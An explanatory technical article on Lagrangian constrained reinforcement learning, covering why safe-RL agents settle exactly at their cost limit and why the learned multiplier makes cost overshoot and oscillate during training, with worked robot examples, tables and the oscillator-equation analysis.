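# Why Lagrangian safe reinforcement learning agents settle at their cost limit

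## Constrained reinforcement learning and the cost limit

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns a task by acting, receiving a numerical reward, and shifting towards the actions that bring more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which counts unsafe events. The agent aims to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost under a limit that a person has chosen. The usual way to enforce the limit is the Lagrangian method, which penalises cost and adjusts the strength of the penalty during training. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes such methods as dominant among safe learning algorithms that don't use a model of their environment. Agents trained this way often finish with an average cost close to the limit rather than well below it, and the cost tends to overshoot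 the limit and oscillate around it before settling there.

### A robot and 25 unsafe steps

Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in November 2019, is an example. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced the tasks. In one of them, a small robot has to drive to a goal area on a flat floor. When it arrives, a new goal appears somewhere else and the rest of the floor stays the same. Between the robot and its goals are hazards, which are circles marked on the floor. The hazards are non-physical, so the robot can drive straight through them, and sometimes that is the quickest way to the goal.

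At each step, the policy, a neural network that maps sensor readings to actions, sets how the robot drives and turns. The robot earns reward for getting closer to the goal and more for reaching it. It incurs a cost of 1 at each step where it does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Two unsafe contacts in the same step still count as 1. After 1,000 steps, the episode ends and the environment shuffles the layout, so memorizing one safe route does not help.

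The episode cost is therefore the number of unsafe steps, not accidents, and ranges from 0 to 1,000. Crossing one hazard slowly over 25 steps adds as much to the cost as clipping its edge 25 times for one step each. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 in all their constrained experiments, so 2.5% of steps may be unsafe on average.

Ray and colleagues chose the limit of 25 rather than deriving it from the robot or the floor, and they call the limit "a human-selected hyperparameter". Safety Gym supplies only the cost signals, so whoever designs the system has to set the limit. Other experimenters chose very different values. For example, in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trained a four-legged robot on a button-pressing task with a limit of 200.

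### The formal problem

Researchers write this down as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost function and a limit $d$. With $J(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns per episode on average, and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected cost, meaning the episode cost it incurs on average, the problem is

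$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

In words: among all policies whose expected cost is at most $d$, find the one with the highest expected reward.

The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy that incurs a cost of 0 in half of its episodes and 50 in the other half meets a limit of 25, as does a policy that incurs 25 every time. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow et al., 2015) uses stricter constraints, which limit either the probability of a high total cost or the average cost over the worst outcomes. The benchmarks that made the Lagrangian method popular use the plain average.

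The problem also ranks permitted policies by reward alone. Under a limit of 25, policies with expected costs of 24 and 3 are both feasible, and the one with more reward wins even if the difference is tiny. Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, marked by the limit, past which reducing cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. That is a reasonable account of what a limit is for, but it depends heavily on the number chosen, and the 25 in Safety Gym is an experimental setting rather than a finding about where that point lies.

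(A detail of notation can mislead here. Many papers, Stooke and colleagues' among them, define $J_C$ as a discounted sum, in which later costs count for less. Under that definition $d$ is no longer a number of steps. Ray and colleagues use the plain sum over the episode, and the figures of 25 steps and 2.5% depend on it.)

### A price that moves

A policy network learns by following the gradient of a single quantity, and the CMDP has two. The Lagrangian joins them:

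$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda \,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The Lagrangian is the expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the amount by which expected cost exceeds the limit. The multiplier $\lambda$ is in units of reward per unit of cost. At $\lambda = 0.2$, an unsafe step that adds one unit of cost raises the Lagrangian only if it also adds more than 0.2 of reward.

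Solving the original CMDP is equivalent to minimizing $\mathcal{L}$ over $\lambda \ge 0$ for each policy, then maximizing the result over policies. If a policy is over the limit, the bracket is positive, and increasing $\lambda$ lowers $\mathcal{L}$ without bound. If a policy is under the limit, the bracket is negative, so $\mathcal{L}$ is smallest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals the reward. The maximization therefore rules out every forbidden policy and ranks the permitted ones by reward.

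In practice nobody solves the inner problem exactly. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price by the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. The procedure is to run the current policy for a batch of episodes, average their costs, subtract the limit, scale the difference by $\alpha$ and add it to the old price. The price rises when cost is above the limit and falls when cost is below it. The $\max$ stops the price at zero, since a negative price would pay the agent for unsafe steps.

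Suppose, for illustration, that the cost limit is $d = 25$, the step size is $\alpha = 0.01$ and the Lagrange multiplier starts at 0.50. A batch with an average cost of 60 raises the multiplier by 0.35, to 0.85. If the policy responds and the next batch averages 40, the multiplier still rises, to 1.00, even though cost has fallen by a third, because the update depends only on the difference between the batch's average cost and the limit. A batch at 20 then lowers the multiplier to 0.95. The multiplier is therefore a running total of past excesses and shortfalls (control engineers call this integral control), and it can be high when the current cost is low.

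The cost limit $d$ affects the policy only through the multiplier update. The term $\lambda d$ does not depend on what the policy does, so for a given $\lambda$, maximizing the Lagrangian is the same as maximizing the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost at each step. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) trains the policy on this penalized reward. It penalizes the hundredth unsafe step in an episode as much as the first, and the penalty does not change when the episode's total cost passes the limit of 25.

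The rule has hardly changed since. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a method for teams of agents, gives the same formula and calls it canonical. Implementations vary, however. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) passes the multiplier's gradient to Adam, a general-purpose optimizer that rescales gradients, so the first change in the multiplier is the same size however far cost is over the limit. The same step size may therefore have a different effect in another codebase.

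The other half of the loop improves the policy, usually with one of two standard algorithms. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) moves the policy towards higher estimated reward but keeps each new policy close to the previous one. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO (proximal policy optimization), which gets a similar effect with less computation. PPO clips the ratio between new and old action probabilities, so that pushing the ratio outside a narrow band brings no further gain. With a multiplier added, the two algorithms are called TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian.

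### Why a limit and not a fixed fine

The theory was developed before deep learning researchers took it up. According to its publisher, Routledge, Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* covers a single controller with several objectives, such as low delays and losses together with high throughput. Altman (1998) had already studied the Lagrangian approach to such problems in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*. In 2005 Vivek Borkar brought a learned multiplier into reinforcement learning, with an algorithm that updates policy and multiplier at different speeds, and Chow and colleagues extended the idea to risk constraints ten years later. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) trained neural networks with thousands of parameters on constrained control tasks, using a method (CPO) that recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update.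 Tessler and colleagues combined a slowly changing multiplier with PPO. In 2019 OpenAI proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration, meaning learning by trial and error without dangerous errors, and released Safety Gym to measure progress on it. Lagrangian methods outperformed CPO on Safety Gym, which surprised Ray and colleagues.

The obvious alternative to a constraint is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe event and run ordinary reinforcement learning. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a constraint, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

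Ray and colleagues argue that nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce a desired level of safety. A penalty that is too small leaves the agent unsafe, while one that is too severe may stop it from learning anything. They also point out that even a penalty that yields a safe final policy does not address safety during training.

The same fixed penalty weight can be too weak for one robot and too strong for another. Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots under a limit of 25% on average motor torque, and compared fixed penalty weights with an adaptive multiplier. With a fixed weight of 0.1, Swimmer still used 32.8% torque, while HalfCheetah used only 13.9%, far below the limit, and its reward fell from 2,989.5 to −0.4. With the adaptive multiplier, HalfCheetah used 26.7% torque, slightly over the limit, and earned a reward of 1,547.1.

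The second part is a weaker argument for the Lagrangian method. A constraint can require an agent to be safe throughout training, but a multiplier that starts low increases only after the agent exceeds the cost limit. Stooke and colleagues note that the convergence proofs rely on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, so many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

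### Three effects

Three effects are easy to run together here: settling at the limit, overshoot and oscillation.

An agent settles at its limit when its policy at the end of training has an expected cost close to $d$, even though the constraint allows any lower value. In an early example from Tessler and colleagues, five of six robots trained with the adaptive multiplier finished within two percentage points of the 25% torque limit. One of the five, Walker2d, is weak evidence because it used 24.6% with no penalty. The sixth, Ant, ended at 15.2%, so the tendency is strong but not universal.

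Overshoot and oscillation concern how training reaches the limit. Overshoot is a rise of expected cost above $d$ before the multiplier has grown enough to prevent it. Oscillation is repeated swings above and below $d$, as the multiplier grows too large, cost falls, the multiplier shrinks and cost rises again. Either can occur in a run that ends exactly at the limit, and a run can also rise to the limit from below and stop there without overshooting. Stooke and colleagues call both inherent to the learning dynamics of the gradient method. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports oscillation and frequent violations even in the improved variants.

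The CMDP as stated above constrains only the final policy, so a final policy with an expected cost of 25 under a limit of 25 satisfies it. Stooke and colleagues also define a stricter problem, in which every policy during training must have expected cost at most $d$. Overshoot and the upper half of every oscillation violate this stricter constraint, but settling at the limit satisfies both.

The average episode cost at the end of training shows whether an agent has settled at the limit. To measure safety during training, Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which is the total cost in a training run divided by the number of steps. At $d = 25$ and 1,000 steps per episode, a rate of 0.025 means that the average cost per training episode equaled the limit. But a run that alternates between episode costs of 0 and 50 has the same rate, a problem Ray and colleagues acknowledge in general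 terms, so detecting oscillation requires the full curve of cost over time.

Damping the swings in cost does not necessarily stop an agent from settling at its cost limit. Stooke and colleagues treat the limit, $d$, as a setpoint, a value that the system should maintain, like the temperature set on a thermostat. Their controller damps the swings but still steers the cost towards $d$.

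## Why the best permitted policy uses the whole limit

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes. The shortcut crosses hazards and earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 50. The detour takes longer and earns a reward of 6 at a cost of 0. The cost limit is 25.

Taking the shortcut in every episode breaks the limit, and taking the detour in every episode wastes reward. But the limit applies to average cost, so the robot can also mix the two. If it takes the shortcut in a share $p$ of episodes, its expected reward and cost are

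$$J = 6 + 4p, \qquad J_C = 50p.$$

Reward rises with $p$, so the best permitted policy has the largest $p$ that the limit allows. That is 0.5, which gives a reward of 8 and a cost of exactly 25. A more careful robot that took the shortcut in 40% of episodes would have a cost of 20 and a reward of 7.6. It would rank lower because it gets no credit for the 5 units of cost it avoided.

If the designer raises the limit to 35, the best share becomes 70% and the reward 8.8. The same calculation works for any limit:

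| Cost limit | Best share of shortcuts | Reward | Expected cost | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 6.8 | 10 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 50% | 8.0 | 25 | 0.08 |
| 35 | 70% | 8.8 | 35 | 0.08 |
| 60 | 100% | 10.0 | 50 | 0 |

The multiplier $\lambda$ in the last column is the penalty per unit of cost at which the two routes tie. With this penalty, the shortcut scores $10 - 50\lambda$ and the detour scores 6, so they tie at $\lambda = 4/50 = 0.08$. The multiplier is also the reward the robot gains from one more unit of limit, so raising the limit from 25 to 35 adds 0.8 reward. Above a limit of 50, the robot already takes the shortcut every time, so raising the limit adds no reward and the multiplier is 0.

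### Either the price is zero or the limit is full

The pattern in the table holds far beyond two routes. Optimization theorists call it complementary slackness. If $\pi^*$ is the best permitted policy and $\lambda^*$ the optimal multiplier, then

$$\lambda^* \bigl(J_C(\pi^*) - d\bigr) = 0.$$

A product is zero only if one of its factors is. So either the multiplier is zero or expected cost equals the limit. (Both can be true at once, as with a limit of exactly 50 in the example.)

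The optimal multiplier minimizes the Lagrangian, so $\lambda = 0$ whenever cost is below the limit. The multiplier can therefore be positive only if cost is exactly at the limit.

The multiplier update has the same property. A positive multiplier stops changing only when cost equals $d$, and a multiplier of zero stays at zero as long as cost is at or below $d$. If training converges, one of these two conditions holds.

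Complementary slackness assumes that at least one policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) uses this assumption to prove that an optimal multiplier exists and to bound it from above. The bound is the difference in reward between the best permitted policy and this safe policy, divided by the safe policy's distance below the limit. In the robot example, the detour earns 2 units less reward and is 25 units below the limit, so the bound is 2/25 = 0.08, which here equals the multiplier. The bound can be very high if even the safest policy is only just under the limit.

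The Lagrangian method looks for the best policy for each value of the Lagrange multiplier and then for the right multiplier, which reverses the order of the original problem. For many optimization problems, the reversed version has a better optimal value than the original, and the difference is called the duality gap. Problems with a convex structure avoid the gap, but reinforcement learning is not convex in the policy. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is still zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy has a cost strictly under the limit.

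Their proof treats the best achievable reward as a function of the limit. Given the best policies for limits of 10 and 40, some policy achieves the average of their rewards at the average of their costs. The best reward at a limit of 25 is therefore at least that average. This makes the function concave, so each further unit of limit adds no more reward than the one before, and a standard theorem then implies that the duality gap is zero. In the robot example, the best Lagrangian value at a multiplier of 0.08 is $6 + 0.08 \times 25 = 8$, the same as the best permitted reward.

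### Randomizing in one state

No fixed multiplier makes the half-and-half policy better than every other policy. At 0.08, the two routes have the same penalized reward, so a robot trained with that multiplier could take the shortcut always, never or half the time and do equally well. The shortcut is the better route at 0.07, where it is worth 6.5, and the worse one at 0.09, where it is worth 5.5.

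So even a perfectly guessed fixed penalty might produce a cost of 0 or 50, which is a worse problem than the difficulty of guessing it before training. *ReLOAD* (2023), which proposes a training method for CMDPs, uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right fixed penalty is enough to produce the constrained optimum. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, explains the flaw with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves with equal probability, every strategy wins equally often, but an opponent who adjusts can beat a player who always chooses rock. Likewise, the constrained optimum has to be a best response to $\lambda^*$ that also leaves the multiplier at that value, and only the policy with a cost of 25 does that.

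Ordinary reinforcement learning always has an optimal deterministic policy, but in a CMDP the best policy may have to randomize. With one constraint and finitely many states and actions, it needs to randomize in at most one state. This result goes back to Altman's book and earlier work.

A policy can be described by its occupancy measure, which records how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so finding the best policy is a linear program. The program has one equation for each state, which balances arrivals against departures, and one inequality for the cost limit. With $n$ states that makes $n + 1$ conditions, and a linear program with $n + 1$ conditions has an optimal solution with at most $n + 1$ nonzero frequencies. In that solution, each visited state has at least one nonzero frequency,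 so if the robot visits every state, at most one state can have a second action.

Suppose the robot also comes to a narrow gap between hazards on every trip, where squeezing through gains 3 units of reward at a cost of 10. That is 0.3 of reward per unit of cost, much better than the shortcut's 0.08. Under a limit of 25, the best policy always squeezes through the gap and uses the remaining 15 units on the shortcut, which it takes 30% of the time. With more hazards, the best policy would still take the opportunities with the most reward per unit of cost first and randomize only at the one where the limit runs out.

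*Age Minimization with Energy and Distortion Constraints* (2023) shows that the optimum for its problem mixes two deterministic policies that differ in at most one state. Both are optimal at the same multiplier, just as the robot's two routes are both optimal at 0.08. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) derives from Altman's theorems that an optimal policy needs at most as many random actions as there are constraints. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that when there is a single limit on long-run average cost, a round-robin policy, which takes turns on a fixed schedule, is also optimal. The robot could therefore average 25 without randomizing by alternating between shortcut and detour, although it would have to remember which route it took last.

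A policy may also not need to randomize when the environment is already random. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) relies on a result that deterministic policies suffice when neither the starting position nor any transition puts positive probability on a single state. For example, a robot that starts at a random point on a continuous floor can take the shortcut from one half of the floor and the detour from the other. Robot simulations with continuous positions are closer to this case than to the finite model, so an agent at its cost limit need not look random.

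### The boundary optimality theorem

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the main point as a theorem without using a multiplier. They consider a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, discounted reward and cost, and all stationary policies, meaning policies that choose an action (possibly at random) from the current state alone. They make two further assumptions:

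- At least one policy meets the limit.
- Every policy that would be optimal without the limit breaks it.

Then every optimal permitted policy has an expected cost of exactly $d$. The paper calls this property well known, and it follows from the linear program above, but the paper's version is useful because it covers every optimal policy and doesn't assume that some policy has an expected cost strictly below $d$.

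If an optimal permitted policy had a cost below the limit, we could mix in a small share of the policy that is best without the limit. The mixture would have a higher return, because the unrestricted policy does. Its cost would also be higher, but a small enough share would keep it within the limit, so the original policy could not have been optimal.

With the robot's numbers, suppose someone claims that taking the shortcut 30% of the time is best, for a reward of 7.2 and a cost of 15. Give the always-shortcut policy a weight $w$ and the claimed optimum the rest. Reward becomes $7.2 + 2.8w$ and cost becomes $15 + 35w$. Any $w$ up to 2/7 is permitted and improves the reward, and at $w = 2/7$ the mixture reaches a reward of 8 and a cost of 25. (The mixing applies to occupancy measures. Averaging the weights of two neural networks would generally not produce such a policy.)

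The second assumption has to cover every policy that is optimal without the limit. If the detour also earned 10, always taking the shortcut would still be optimal without the limit and would still break it. But the detour would be just as good, so a policy could earn the maximum reward at a cost of 0, 10 or 25. The best permitted policy has to use the whole limit only if obeying the limit lowers the maximum reward the agent can earn.

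A neural network may not be able to represent every policy, so Fan and colleagues add a corollary. If the network can attain the same best reward as the full set of policies, its best permitted settings also lie at the limit. Gradient training may still stop at a worse setting whose cost is below the limit.

They then ask what such an interior policy is missing. Let $g_r$ and $g_c$ be the gradients of reward and cost, which are the directions in which a small change to the network's parameters raises each one fastest. A step along $g_c$ that uses up a fraction $\beta$ of the unused limit changes the reward by approximately

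$$\beta \,\bigl(d - J_C\bigr)\, \frac{\langle g_r, g_c \rangle}{\lVert g_c \rVert^2}.$$

The last factor is the change in reward per unit of cost near the current policy. The robot's only parameter is $p$, and its reward and cost gradients are 4 and 50, so this rate is again $200/2500 = 0.08$. At a shortcut share of 30%, 10 units of the limit are unused. Using 5 of them raises the share to 40%, the cost to 20 and the reward by 0.4.

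This conversion holds only if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, so that the change that raises cost also raises reward, and the unused part of the limit is small relative to the curvature of the two functions. If slower driving were both safer and better rewarded at some point in training, the exchange rate would be negative and using more of the limit would reduce reward. As Fan and colleagues acknowledge, an agent under the limit is therefore not necessarily missing reward.

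### An algorithm that steers towards the limit

Their algorithm, boundary-seeking policy gradient (BSPG), builds the theorem into the update. Each step has two parts. One takes the reward gradient and removes its component along the cost gradient, which leaves a direction that improves reward without changing cost, to a first approximation. The other moves the policy along the cost gradient in proportion to its distance from the limit. Above the limit this lowers cost, and below the limit it raises cost. With $g_r^{\perp}$ for the part of the reward gradient that remains, and ignoring a small constant that prevents division by zero, the update direction is

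$$g_r^{\perp} \;-\; \eta\,\bigl(J_C - d\bigr)\,\frac{g_c}{\lVert g_c \rVert},$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the pull towards the limit.

BSPG keeps no running multiplier, but the update is algebraically the same as a Lagrangian step with the multiplier

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\langle g_r, g_c \rangle}{\lVert g_c \rVert^2} + \frac{\eta\,(J_C - d)}{\lVert g_c \rVert}.$$

This coefficient can be negative. For the robot at a 30% share and $\eta = 1$, it is $0.08 - 0.2 = -0.12$, so the update rewards each unit of cost with 0.12. The ordinary Lagrangian method stops its multiplier at zero to prevent this, so below the limit it can remove the penalty on cost but can't reward cost.

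Fan and colleagues prove that cost converges to the limit $d$, whether it starts above or below it, if the gradients are exact, the step sizes are suitable and the cost gradient never vanishes. With a suitable constant step size, the average squared distance from the limit over $T$ updates shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. They don't claim the same for the version they run, which is built on PPO and uses data to estimate both the gradients and the distance from the limit.

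The convergence proof doesn't assume that the limit reduces the reward the agent can earn, which seems to me the main weakness of the method. Suppose the best route has a cost of 10 and the limit is 25. The agent should stay at 10. BSPG would still push the cost up towards 25 under the conditions of the proof, and the extra unsafe steps would earn nothing or lose reward. The algorithm is only appropriate if the designer already knows that the best unrestricted policy exceeds the limit.

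The experimental evidence is thin. Fan and colleagues tested BSPG on one task, SafetyPointGoal1-v0, in which a simple robot drives to goals past hazards. They compared it with CRPO, which switches between improving reward and reducing cost depending on whether the policy meets the limit, and ESPO, which combines the two gradients according to how they interact. They tracked episode reward, episode cost and the absolute difference between cost and limit. BSPG had the highest reward and stayed near the limit, while both competitors settled well below it. The paper presents learning curves but no table of scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. It also has no PPO-Lagrangian or TRPO-Lagrangian baseline, so the experiment can't show whether BSPG tracks the limit better than an ordinary Lagrange multiplier does.

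### When cost ends somewhere else

The simplest exception is a limit that doesn't bind because the unrestricted optimum already meets it. Under a limit of 60, the robot takes the shortcut every time, has a cost of 50 and leaves 10 units unused. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) handles this case separately in its proof, where the multiplier is zero and the unrestricted optimum is the solution. A looser limit therefore makes settling at the limit less likely.

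At the other extreme, there may be no policy that can meet the limit. Suppose the detour had the lowest available cost, 30, and the limit were still 25. Every batch would then exceed the limit by at least 5 on average, and with a step size of 0.01 the multiplier would rise by at least 0.05 after each batch, without end. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) states formally that the penalty term has no finite maximum over $\lambda$ when the constraint is infeasible. If training worked well, the robot would end up taking the detour and exceeding the limit by 5.

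If the limit is 0, the detour meets it exactly, so a solution exists. But no policy can have a cost strictly below 0, so the usual guarantee of a finite multiplier no longer applies. The multiplier can also never fall, because cost can't be negative, so a single unsafe batch raises it permanently.

The policy class may also be unable to express the mixture. If a robot must commit to one route for good, a limit of 25 permits only the detour, which has a cost of 0 and a reward of 6, while a mixture would earn 8. Under a limit of 49, the loss would be 3.92, nearly the whole difference in reward between the routes. The duality gap also returns, because the dual problem still has a value of 8 at the limit of 25. *Duty-Cycled RSU Sleep Scheduling for Green V2I Corridors* (2026), on switching roadside communication units off to save energy, describes this remaining gap as one of representation.

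Designers may choose to accept that loss. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, which few passengers would want. But deterministic policies are harder to compute. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

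Standard neural policies output a probability distribution over actions, so they can randomize, but they are usually limited by how accurately they can approximate a given policy. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within $\epsilon$ in every state, the two occupancy measures differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this bound is $100\epsilon$, so small errors can add up over a long task, but a sufficiently flexible network can make this difference as small as required.

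Finally, training can fail to find the best permitted policy even though the network could represent it. CRPO and ESPO may be examples, since BSPG found policies that earned more reward on the same task at a cost closer to the limit. A Lagrangian run can also end below its limit if training stops while the multiplier is still falling from an earlier peak.

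## Why cost overshoots and oscillates during training

The cost of the robot with two routes overshoots the limit and then oscillates when the robot trains with the plain multiplier update. As before, the limit is 25, and the shortcut is the better route only while the multiplier is below 0.08. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0, the step size is 0.001, and the robot finds the best policy for the current multiplier before every batch.

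| Batch | Multiplier | Best route | Cost | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | shortcut | 50 | +0.025 |
| 2 | 0.025 | shortcut | 50 | +0.025 |
| 3 | 0.05 | shortcut | 50 | +0.025 |
| 4 | 0.075 | shortcut | 50 | +0.025 |
| 5 | 0.10 | detour | 0 | −0.025 |
| 6 | 0.075 | shortcut | 50 | +0.025 |
| 7 | 0.10 | detour | 0 | −0.025 |

The cost is twice the limit in the first four batches because the multiplier has not yet reached 0.08. After that, the multiplier alternates between 0.075 and 0.10 forever, and the cost alternates between 50 and 0.

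The average cost approaches the limit of 25. It is 26 after 100 batches and 25.1 after 1,000. But no single policy during training has a cost of 25. If training stops after batch 1,000, the robot always takes the shortcut, but after one more batch it never does.

A smaller step size doesn't help. With a step of 0.0003, the multiplier ends up alternating between 0.075 and 0.0825, which is much closer to 0.08, but the cost still jumps between 50 and 0. The initial overshoot also lengthens from 4 batches to 11.

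### A quarter of a cycle late

The cost swings because the multiplier is a running total of how far past costs were above or below the limit, which is the integral control mentioned earlier. The swings are smooth because a neural network changes its behavior gradually.

Suppose cost has just risen above the limit. The multiplier is still low because little excess cost has accumulated. It keeps rising as long as cost is above the limit, even after cost has begun to fall, so it peaks when cost returns to the limit. The penalty is then at its strongest, so the policy keeps getting safer and cost drops below the limit. The multiplier begins to fall, but from far too high a value, so cost continues to fall for a while. By the time cost has climbed back to the limit, the multiplier is at its lowest point and the next overshoot begins.

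The multiplier therefore peaks a quarter of a cycle after cost does. Stooke and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a four-legged robot on the button-pressing task with a cost limit of 200. Cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, with a 90-degree shift between the two curves that they describe as characteristic of badly tuned integral controllers. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes a cycle of too little penalty followed by too much to the same delay.

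The two-route robot's cost also oscillates if the robot adjusts its share of shortcuts gradually. Suppose the robot starts with a share of 50%, a cost of 25 and a multiplier of 0, and its learning rate makes cost initially rise by 2 per batch. With a multiplier step size of 0.001, cost then swings between about 12 and 38 and the multiplier between 0 and 0.16, with each full cycle taking 40 batches. The average cost matches the limit, but the swings never shrink.

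### The oscillator equation

The mathematics is older than deep reinforcement learning. In 1988, Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, studied neural networks that minimize a function $f(x)$ subject to $g(x) = 0$. In our case $x$ stands for the policy's parameters, $f$ is the negative of the reward, and $g$ is expected cost minus the limit. If training takes very small steps, two equations describe it:

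$$\dot{x} = -\nabla f - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \dot{\lambda} = \alpha\, g(x).$$

A dot means the rate of change over training. The first equation moves the parameters towards lower $f$ and, in proportion to the multiplier, towards lower cost. The second is the multiplier update. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives a single equation, here in the form that Stooke and colleagues use:

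$$\ddot{x} + A\,\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\,\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g.$$

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction. The first term is the acceleration of the parameters. It appears because excess cost acts on the policy indirectly, by changing the multiplier, which then changes the direction in which the policy is moving. As a result, the policy behaves as if it had inertia.

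The last term is the spring, which pulls cost towards the limit from either side, more strongly the further away cost is. A larger multiplier step size $\alpha$ makes the spring stiffer.

The middle term is the friction, and its strength depends on the damping matrix $A$, which contains the curvature of $f$ plus $\lambda$ times the curvature of $g$. Curvature slows the motion when extra cost brings less and less extra reward, because the incentive to go further over the limit weakens as cost rises.

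The two-route robot has no such friction. Its reward and cost both rise linearly with the share of shortcuts, so their curvatures are zero and the oscillation never dies down. When Platt and Barr used their method to decode noisy signals, the objective was also linear and the plain method produced undamped oscillations. They had to add a quadratic penalty to make it converge.

They also give an energy argument for when the swings die out. With the step size included, the total energy is

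$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \dot{x} \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\, g(x)^2, \qquad \dot{E} = -\,\dot{x}^{\top} A\, \dot{x}.$$

If $A$ is positive definite, there is friction in every direction, so any motion loses energy. A system that stays bounded then comes to rest with the constraint satisfied. Platt and Barr show that this always happens when $f$ is quadratic and the constraint is piecewise linear. But with a neural network policy, the curvature isn't guaranteed to be positive in every direction, and motion along a direction of negative curvature gains energy.

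(The equation is for a constraint that must hold exactly. For a cost limit, it applies only while the multiplier is above zero.)

### A worked solution

The equation is easy to solve when there is only one direction of motion. Let $e$ be expected cost minus the limit. Then

$$\ddot{e} + a\,\dot{e} + \alpha b\, e = 0,$$

where $a$ is the friction and $b$ measures how strongly the policy's cost responds to the multiplier. Suppose cost has just reached the limit from below while the multiplier is 0, although the optimal multiplier is $\lambda^*$. So $e(0) = 0$, and since nothing yet opposes the pull of reward, cost is rising at a rate of $\dot{e}(0) = b\lambda^*$. If $\alpha b > a^2/4$, the solution is

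$$e(t) = \frac{b\lambda^*}{\omega}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{a t}{2}\right) \sin(\omega t), \qquad \omega = \sqrt{\alpha b - \frac{a^2}{4}}.$$

This is a sine wave whose amplitude shrinks over time. If $\alpha b$ is smaller than $a^2/4$, the damping is strong enough that cost rises once and then drifts back to the limit without crossing it.

The table below uses $a = 0.1$ and $b = \lambda^* = 1$. Total violation is the sum of all excesses above the limit over an indefinitely long run.

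| Step size $\alpha$ | First peak above limit | Period (iterations) | First dip below limit | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8.3 | no oscillation | none | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 5.5 | 73 | 0.9 | 119 |
| 0.04 | 3.6 | 32 | 1.6 | 45 |

Raising the multiplier's step size from 0.01 to 0.04 cuts the first peak by about a third and the total violation by more than half. But the second peak is 20% as high as the first, compared with 3% at the smaller step size. The swings decay at the same rate over time in both cases, but they come faster at the larger step size, so they shrink less from one peak to the next.

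So a change that reduces oscillation can increase overshoot. The slowest multiplier in the table doesn't oscillate, but it has the highest peak and by far the largest total violation.

This happens because the multiplier can only rise from 0 to $\lambda^*$ by accumulating excess cost. The excesses minus the shortfalls must add up to $\lambda^*/\alpha$, which is 1,000, 100 and 25 in the three rows. Friction doesn't change this total. Starting the multiplier close to $\lambda^*$ would reduce it, but the designer would have to know $\lambda^*$ in advance. Stooke and colleagues point out that even a multiplier that starts close to $\lambda^*$ can drift away, because each iteration only partly optimizes the policy.

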